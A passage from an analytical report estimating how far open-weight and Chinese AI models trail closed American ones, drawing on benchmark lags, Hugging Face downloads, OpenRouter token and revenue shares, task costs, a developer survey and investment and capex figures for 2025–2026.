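The estimate is a range because GLM-5.3 scores between GPT-5.4, from seven months earlier, and GPT-5.5, from six months earlier. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

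This is longer than the four months that AISI found on narrow tasks, but the gap has not necessarily grown, because the two organisations used different benchmarks and counted back from different dates. AISI counted from GLM-5.2's release, while Epoch AI counted from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least three weeks. The best closed models also improved sharply in April with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match that improvement. Six months later, GLM-5.3 had come close to both models' scores without reaching either.

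Two other estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag as AISI's narrow tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 cyber tasks and put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task the best models could handle was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed ones.

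All four organisations put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with Epoch AI's general estimate of four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open models in general capability but may not narrow the cybersecurity gap, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI also estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones overall. It has published evaluations since September 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

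In its report of May 1, 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, with V4 Pro close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

CAISI calculates the lag using item response theory, which the ECI also uses, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its formula has no slope parameter, so CAISI assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Each subject has the same weight, however many benchmarks it contains.

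On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, as on Arena. V4 Pro had 800 points, Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

The next table shows some of the scores behind these estimates, with GLM-5.2's results from July added.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
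|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

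The two programming tests are the best evidence here for contamination or tuning. DeepSeek V4 Pro is only five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, but 16 points behind on the private one, PortBench. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, yet it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. But the two tests involve different tasks, since models must rewrite a whole program in another programming language for PortBench and repair existing code for SWE-bench Verified.

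The other rows are less clear. All the models score near or above 90% in science and mathematics, which leaves no room for a large gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on it, almost as much as on the private tests. Much of the gap on the private tests may therefore come from their difficulty rather than their secrecy.

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. The drop from eight months to six is hard to interpret because CAISI changed the tests. It removed ARC-AGI-2, which had counted for a fifth of the earlier result and on which V4 Pro did badly. That probably made Chinese models look better. But CAISI also added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

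### CAISI's choice of tests and its interest in the result

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so one of the two competing countries is judging the other's models. Its first DeepSeek announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title and warned of risks to American national security. An agency with that outlook could find a long lag by choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly.

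CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results for V4 Pro. This rules out choosing tests after the fact, at least for the eight-month estimate, which uses the whole set. One chart in the same report does select benchmarks by result, contrasting those DeepSeek chose with those on which V4 Pro lags. The commitment doesn't show that the set was a fair sample of what people use models for. With equal weights, cybersecurity and abstract puzzles made up two-fifths of the total, and V4 Pro was weak at both. Someone who wants help with science questions would find a much smaller gap.

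CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Its estimates are in line with others. Epoch AI, which is outside government, found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and the 17-benchmark study found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks matches CAISI's, though the two institutes work together and are not fully independent.

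Outsiders can repeat most of CAISI's tests on the downloaded weights because the questions are public, but they can't repeat PortBench, which shows one of the largest gaps. CAISI has promised to describe PortBench in more detail, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them.

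## Downloads, token traffic and revenue

Tests of what a model can do don't measure how much people use it. Nobody has a complete record of use, because anyone can run an open-weight model on private machines and most developers of closed models don't share their usage data. Researchers rely on three partial measures. Hugging Face counts downloads of each model and lists the altered versions that people upload. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models, counts the tokens each model reads and writes. Researchers multiply those tokens by the models' prices to estimate what customers pay.

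Nobody can download a closed model, so download counts are useful only for comparing open models from different countries or companies. Token and revenue figures cover both kinds of model, but only for the customers of one marketplace.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

The Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of new fine-tuned models and other derivatives were based on Chinese models.

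The US and Chinese shares of downloads add up to only a third of the total. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calculated them from Hugging Face's internal download records. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% of downloads, and online or international groups had 23.8%. Many of these uploaders repackage other people's models. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads, about as much as either country. A download of its version of a Qwen model counts for an online group rather than for China. China's lead over the US is only 1.3 points, so crediting downloads differently could easily widen or reverse it.

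The Stanford brief also omits that Longpre and colleagues counted only models created within the past year, so the shares do not describe "all" downloads. They excluded older models because software often downloads these automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, fetches a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers run certain tests. The researchers also counted at most one download per user per day. These precautions are sensible, but excluding older models probably lowers the American share, since many of the most downloaded older models are American.

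Longpre and colleagues included image, speech and video models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, so it is better suited to comparing language models. But it counted every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from the same machine.

| Origin | Downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | 1,150 million |
| – of which Qwen | 942 million |
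| United States | 723 million |
| – of which Llama | 476 million |
| Europe | 163 million |

On this count, China passed the United States in late July 2025, but its lead depends on one company's models, Qwen. Without them, China would have about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American total. If we leave out Llama too, the United States is only slightly ahead, with 247 million.

Qwen's lead in turn depends on small models. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of that size had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. By late May, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads in total, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. The most downloaded models are therefore not the ones within a few months of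 the frontier. Small models are cheap to run, and programmers often use them to test software, so some of these downloads involve no real use.

To allow for size, Lambert and Brand calculate a "relative adoption metric":

score = the model's downloads / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The tenth-ranked model of its size had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score, the ratio of the two, was 4.8. American models do better on this measure than in raw download totals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 six months after its release, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after one month and 7 after three.

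### Derivative models

Derivatives show which models people build on. Uploaders name the base model when they post a derivative, and Lambert and Brand used these labels to sort new derivatives by the base model's country. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of all new derivatives, so very few were built on other Chinese models.

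Stanford's 63% is an earlier figure from the same project. The brief calls these "Chinese fine-tuned or derivative models", but "Chinese" describes only the base model, and the person who fine-tuned it may live anywhere.

This count gives every upload equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Lambert and Brand required more than five downloads and excluded copies that only change the file format, but a wave of spam in June 2024 still distorted their chart. The count also misses companies that fine-tune a model for internal use, since they usually have no reason to upload the result.

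Downloads can understate use as well. A company can download a model once and then serve millions of customers from its own copy. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China, so Hugging Face's figures may understate Chinese use in particular.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers, mainly software developers, choose a model for each request and pay per token. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor, analysed 100 trillion of these tokens. Open-weight models' share had grown to about a third by late 2025. Over the year to November, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and open models from elsewhere 13.7%.

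Open models then took over much of the traffic. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. This count doesn't show how much of the total use went to open-weight models. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that around the middle of 2026 they had 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to either open-weight or proprietary models.

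Press reports of China's share are hard to compare because they divide by different totals. The headline of ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, a Ukrainian report from February 2026, says that Chinese models had captured 61% of the global market. That figure is their share of the tokens that went through OpenRouter's ten most used models in one week (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). The whole platform handled 12.1 trillion, so the Chinese share of its traffic was at least 44%, and OpenRouter is a small part of the global market. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CNBC for a range that covers all OpenRouter traffic.

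The most recent figures are for the week ending November 22, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. Together these are less than the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in all, apparently because they include only the nine most used models.

| Period | Chinese share | Share of what | Source |
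|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% (open models only) | All tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73% | The ten most used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| Late February 2026 | 61% | The ten most used models | ITC.ua |
| February to July 2026 | Over 30%, at times 46% | All tokens | The Decoder |
| November 16–22, 2026 | 85% | The nine most used models | Yicai Global |

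Chinese models had a majority of all tokens in the November week, with a share between 53% and 91% depending on who made the models outside the top nine. But a single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, had 31% of all tokens, so the Chinese share could fall quickly if its users switched to models from other countries.

### What a token count leaves out

Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to over 50% during 2025, according to Dataconomy. Agents use tokens very quickly because they usually send the model the whole history of their task again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens in total. Providers cache their processing of the repeated text and charge much less for reading it again.

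Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that these cache reads made up about 90% of the volume of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September. They cost around 0.6 cents per million tokens, so a trillion of them cost about $6,000. A trillion input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost $5 million at the list price in February, before any discount for caching. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of the value of the work.

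Giveaways also inflate the totals. Dataconomy reports that developer tools offered the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 for free in early 2026, which raised its token count.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that the platform handles just under 1% of the market for model access through APIs. People who join it want to try many models and switch easily, so they are probably more willing than others to use open ones. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's figures also leave out chat apps such as ChatGPT and open models on private servers. These gaps lead to undercounting of both open and proprietary models, by unknown amounts. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it favours models that have no API elsewhere.

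Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, calls download counts "very noisy" but notes that they agree with almost every other measure of adoption. This agreement holds for countries but much less for companies. Qwen dominates downloads and derivatives, while DeepSeek had far more traffic on OpenRouter. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens there in January 2025, but by August it no longer appeared in the data, which includes only the ten most used open models each month. People continued to download Llama.

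### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Nagle and Yue estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens on OpenRouter by the lowest price any provider charged. From May to September 2025, open models had 20.67% of the tokens and 4.18% of the estimated revenue. Closed models had the other 96% of revenue, the figure that later reports quote. The average price per token, weighted by use, was 15.66% as high for open models as for closed ones.

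The price difference accounts for almost all of the gap between closed models' share of tokens and their share of revenue. If closed models cost $1 per unit of tokens and open models cost 15.66 cents, customers who buy 79.33 closed units and 20.67 open units pay $79.33 for the closed units and $3.24 for the open ones. Closed models therefore account for 96% of the $82.57 spent.

Mozilla's count of the top ten models is from August 2026, almost a year after Nagle and Yue's data ends. We can repeat the calculation with Tunguz's token share to see whether both findings could hold at the same time.

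| Open share of tokens | Open price relative to closed | Closed share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20.7% (May to September 2025) | 15.7% | 96% |
| 69.1% | 15.7% | 74% |
| 69.1% | 2% | 96% |

At the 2025 price ratio, closed models would still earn about three-quarters of the revenue with less than a third of the tokens. To keep 96% of the revenue, they would have to cost about 50 times as much per token as open models. That price gap is possible if most open-model traffic is cheap cache reads, but the 2025 revenue share is not evidence for it.

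Average prices on OpenRouter have fallen. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that the platform's revenue per token dropped by about 60% between March and July 2026, while Chinese open models grew to over half of its use. OpenRouter charges a percentage fee, so its revenue per token roughly follows the average price. If open models had gone from zero to half of all tokens at the 2025 price ratio, the average price would have fallen by only 42%. The new traffic was probably cheaper than that ratio implies, although lower prices for closed models could also have contributed.

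When Mozilla launched its report, it wrote that open models handle roughly a third of use but capture only 4% of revenue. These figures come from different periods. Aubakirova and colleagues found the one-third share for late 2025, but the 4% dates from a period when open models had a fifth of the tokens. With a third of the tokens and the same price ratio, they would have had about 7% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the figures for the same period, 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue.

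The sums behind these percentages are small. In the week of September 14, 2025, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did not receive all of the $76,000, because any company can host an open model and keep what its customers pay. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. A developer may therefore earn little from an open model's popularity, which gives it a reason to reconsider releasing the weights.

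Nagle and Yue argue that customers waste money on closed models. They looked for cases where an open model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks, and estimated that switching would save customers $24.8 billion a year worldwide. The estimate extrapolates from 1% of the market and assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers need. Open models lag further on private tests than on public ones, so some of the apparently better open models may be worse in practice. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, a summary for the foundation, Nagle (2025) gives other reasons why customers stay with closed models: they have adapted their work to a particular model, trust a familiar supplier, want contractual guarantees, or worry about using a Chinese model.

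### What a task costs

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because some models use many more tokens than others for the same work. Artificial Analysis also calculates the average cost of completing a task in its tests. According to a July 2026 Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, this average was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable.

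Fable cost almost three times as much as K3, and K3 cost about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model. The open-weight models closest to the frontier were not the very cheap ones. K3's weights were not yet available, so its figure is Moonshot's own price, without competition from other hosts. Other hosts can charge noticeably less than the developer. For example, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

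An average cost per task doesn't measure how often the model got the task right. When a person or program can check simple work cheaply, a user can afford many failed attempts at $0.04 each. A mistake in a long or sensitive task may cost far more than the $2.71 saved. Some companies have found the cheaper models good enough. According to The Decoder, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions.

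These prices are already out of date. DeepSeek significantly raised the prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Its V4.1 Flash was still the most used model on OpenRouter in October. Yicai Global cites a survey by the bank UBS that found Chinese developers had gross profit margins of mostly 20% to 40%, so their low prices do not necessarily mean they sell at a loss. Gross margins leave out the cost of developing the next model.

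### The hardware for Kimi K3

Anyone who runs a model privately pays for hardware instead of tokens. Kimi K3's published files take up about 1.56 terabytes, even in a compressed format. According to Tom's Hardware, the makers of vLLM call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors to run the model, and several connected servers to handle customer traffic. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more processors, and Mozilla concludes that most people who have the weights can't run the model.

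Many large open models use a design called mixture of experts, which keeps computing costs down by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion out of a trillion. The server still has to keep all the parameters in memory, because the next token may need different ones. A hosting company can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of customers, while a small firm with a few requests an hour would leave expensive processors idle most of the day.

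Smaller open models avoid this problem. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single Nvidia B300 in compressed form and needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory. The B300 is still a data-centre processor, so most users get the low prices of the best open models through a hosting company. They depend on that company much as they would on the developer of a closed model, but they can switch hosts without changing models.

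### Mozilla's developer survey

A survey can include private use that neither Hugging Face nor OpenRouter can measure. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026, all of whom were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports these results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
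| Users who run them in a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |

Half of the developers used both kinds of model, and more used open models than closed ones. Each production rate covers only the developers who used that kind of model. Multiplying it by the share of developers who used that kind gives the share of all developers who had one in production, which was about 40% for open models and about 45% for closed ones.

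Users of open models most often complained about deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and rarely about the models' performance. The rate at which companies ran open models in production varied little with company size, from 53% to 57%. For closed models, the rate rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise cannot be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. Another possibility is that large companies care more about the guarantees and supplier relationships that Nagle describes.

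Mozilla admits to advocacy, and its launch post urges readers to be "owners, not renters" and declares that the debate about whether open models can compete is over. This is a reason for caution about which results it emphasises, although Mozilla also published the production gap, which weakens its case. The launch post mentions "950+ developers", not 1,494. That figure may refer to the 954 professional developers whose answers SlashData used for the comparison by company size.

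The survey counts developers, not how much work their models do. Someone who tries a small Qwen model on a laptop counts the same as someone whose product sends Claude a billion tokens a day. This helps explain how 79% of developers could use open models while most of the money went to closed ones.

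## Private investment and what the figures leave out

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Revenue therefore covered a little less than half of its operating costs, and the rest had to come from money it had raised.

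Figures for how much AI companies raise usually come from Stanford HAI's AI Index. For 2025, it reports $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out what large companies spend on data centres from profits and loans, for which the ratio is closer to 7 to 1.

### What the AI Index counts

Stanford HAI takes its figures from the data company Quid, which sorts investment in AI companies into four categories.

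| Category | What happens | Worldwide total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Venture capital funds and other investors put money into a company privately | $344.7 billion |
| Mergers and acquisitions | One company buys or merges with another | $214.4 billion |
| Minority stakes | An investor buys part of a company without gaining control | $22.6 billion, together with public offerings |
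| Public offerings | A company sells shares on a stock exchange | (included above) |

The AI Index calls the sum of all four categories "corporate investment". It reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 129.9% from 2024. "Private investment" is only the first category, and it covers only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It grew by 127.5%.

The larger total is not a better measure of the money available for developing AI. When one company buys another, the payment goes to the previous owners, who need not spend it on AI. The total may also omit some deals that resemble acquisitions. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from the start-up Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion to license its technology, without buying the company.

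Stanford HAI breaks down private investment by country, but not corporate investment.

| | Private, 2013–24 | Private, 2025 | Private, 2013–25 | Generative AI, 2025 | Newly funded companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $471.4 billion | $285.9 billion | $757.3 billion | $163.6 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $119.4 billion | $12.4 billion | $131.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 161 |
| United Kingdom | $28.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $34.1 billion | – | 172 |
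| US total divided by China's | 3.9 | 23 | 5.7 | 111 | 12 |

The first column is the difference between the third and the second. Over those twelve years, American companies raised about four times as much as Chinese ones, so the 23 to 1 ratio is recent. The growth rates in the AI Index imply a ratio of about 12 to 1 for 2024. The ratio then doubled in a year because private investment rose by 160% in the United States and 32% in China.

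Generative AI, which includes language models, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the ratio for 2025 would be about 11 to 1.

A few very large deals also strongly affect the totals. Quid recorded 5,505 private investments in 2025, and 28 of them exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times China's total. If Quid counted that round in full, the ratio of US to Chinese investment would have been 20 to 1 without it, so the timing of a single deal can noticeably change the comparison between countries.

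Investment is counted under the country of the company that receives it. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank from Japan and MGX from Abu Dhabi, and their money counts towards the American total. The figures therefore show that companies in the United States received 23 times more than companies in China, although Stanford HAI writes that the United States is "committing" 23 times more.

### Companies that pay for their own models

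The $1.5 billion of private investment in generative AI in China is far less than Chinese companies spent on it. DeepSeek, which developed the best-known Chinese model of 2025, first raised money from outside investors in 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, so it added nothing to the 2025 total. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent develop models inside much larger businesses, as do Google and Meta.

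Companies record most of this internal spending as capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). The latest full-year figures for the Chinese companies are in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026). The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, roughly the rate Alibaba Group (2026) used in its latest results.

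| | Latest full year | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion | Over $210 billion |
| ByteDance | About $25 billion | Unknown |
| Alibaba | $18.8 billion (year to March 2026) | $7.5 billion |
| Tencent | $11.8 billion | $12.1 billion |

The three Chinese companies spent about $56 billion, so the four American companies spent just over seven times as much. ByteDance's capital spending alone was twice the private investment in all Chinese AI companies.

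Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up quarterly American spending and found that it had risen 84% in a year. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) reports that Tencent spent more in the quarter than in all of 2025. Alibaba's quarterly capex rose 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

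ByteDance's spending is the main uncertainty. In May 2026, The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reported that the company planned to spend just over 200 billion yuan that year, while The Straits Times reported that it was discussing as much as $70 billion. If ByteDance spent a quarter of either amount between July and September, the ratio of the American companies' spending to the Chinese companies' was between six and eight to one, with no sign of a move towards 23 to 1.

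Adding capex to private investment for the latest full year gives roughly $696 billion for the United States and $68 billion for China, or about 10 to 1. These totals count some money twice. A start-up that raises $10 billion may pay much of it to Amazon or Microsoft for computing power, and the cloud company may then spend it on more data centres. The double counting probably inflates the American total more, because American start-ups raise much more. Neither total includes government guidance funds.

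### What capex includes and omits

Capital expenditure covers more than AI. Amazon's was $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion. Much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

A comparison based on capex can also miss large amounts of AI spending. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing. Those payments were therefore about 86 billion yuan, slightly more than the quarter's capex. Tencent recorded them under operating cash flow, so counting only capex leaves out about half of the combined total.

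Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they are ready. Fitzgerald is not sure that even Meta's 20% will appear in its capex.

One of the AI Index's figures for capital spending looks wrong. Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion for 2025, but *Hyperscalers Plan $700B Data Center Spending Surge in 2026* (2026) gives $91 billion. Fitzgerald's data support the lower figure. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 114% more than a year earlier, so it spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that rate would total $96 billion.

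Companies used to pay for most of this out of their profits, but the American ones now borrow heavily. Mantell and Stewart report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In China, ByteDance recently took out a loan of about $30 billion, the largest in its history, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). These bonds and loans fit none of Quid's four categories.

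### What the money buys

All these ratios compare dollars, but a dollar does not buy the same amount in both countries. Salaries are generally lower in China, which matters most for start-ups that spend much of their money on staff. Data centres also cost much less to build there. Ke Yan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, argues that adjusting for local costs narrows the spending gap.

Building costs can explain only part of the gap, because most of the money is spent on equipment. Google spent about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking in the third quarter, and 35% on data centres. If a Chinese company bought the same mix of equipment and buildings, and paid the same for equipment but half as much for buildings, it could build for $82.50 what costs Google $100. Adjusting for that difference would reduce a 7.4-to-1 ratio to about 6 to 1.

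Chinese companies are at a disadvantage in buying equipment because American export rules make it hard for them to get Nvidia's advanced chips. The same money may therefore buy them less computing power. They also build abroad, where Chinese construction prices do not apply. ByteDance, for example, has a $25 billion project in Thailand.

### Funding rounds and listings in 2026

The AI Index's latest figures stop at the end of 2025, and the leading developers have raised far more since then. The table shows the main deals. A company's value is "post-money" if it includes the new investment and "pre-money" if it does not.

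| Company | 2026 | Type | Amount | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February | Private | $20 billion | – |
| OpenAI | March | Private | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May | Private | $65 billion | – |
| SpaceX, which merged with xAI | June | Listing | $75 billion | – |
| OpenAI | November | Private | $11 billion, rising to as much as $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
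| Anthropic | November | Listing | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot AI | May | Private | Over $2 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | June | Private | Over $7.4 billion | Over $50 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Summer | Private | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Z.ai | September | Shares and convertible bonds | $5 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | October | Private | $12 billion (reported) | – |

Headline funding amounts can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion from its March funding round as "committed capital". Amazon promised $50 billion of it, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for 90% of the round. Amazon and Nvidia also sell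 computing power or chips to AI companies, so some of their investment is likely to return to them as sales.

Investors had become more cautious by November. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but settled for less while AI shares were falling, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports $15 billion for the same round. The xAI figure is from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

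Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, but reports differ on its size. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) counts only the shares sold in the offering. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gives a total of more than $107 billion, which includes $26 billion in planned private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $1.9 billion of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic's founders, rather than the company, for shares they sold.

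Quid classes a stock market listing as a public offering, so listings should be missing from the private investment total for 2026. Anthropic's listing alone was more than three times the worldwide total for public offerings and minority stakes in 2025. Money that a company raises on the stock market after listing doesn't count as private investment either. This already affects the Chinese figures. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai began a sale in September to raise another $5 billion on the stock market. That amount equals 40% of all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

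DeepSeek's first outside round was unusual because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about $3 billion of the money himself. A state-backed fund put in only about $150 million. *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (Outlook Business, 2026) adds that most investors received no voting rights and must keep their stakes for five years. It also gives the $65 billion figure for Anthropic. *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* (trend, 2026) reports a second round in October, though Nairametrics described that deal as nearing completion.

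China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports Moonshot's first funding round of the year, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* (2026) reports its second. Moonshot has since closed a final private round at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to list in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The amount raised in that round is not public.

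Even without the reported DeepSeek deal in October, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about $12.9 billion in 2026. That is more than all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025, and almost nine times the part that went to generative AI. The private rounds in the table add up to $218 billion for the American companies and $25 billion for the Chinese ones, or about 9 to 1. The ratio of 111 to 1 for generative AI is clearly out of date, but 9 to 1 is not a forecast of the AI Index's next ratio, which will cover thousands of smaller deals.

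### Money for open and closed developers

The AI Index does not show how much private investment goes to developers of open-weight models. It divides the total into 25 areas of business, and the largest, with $143.2 billion in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

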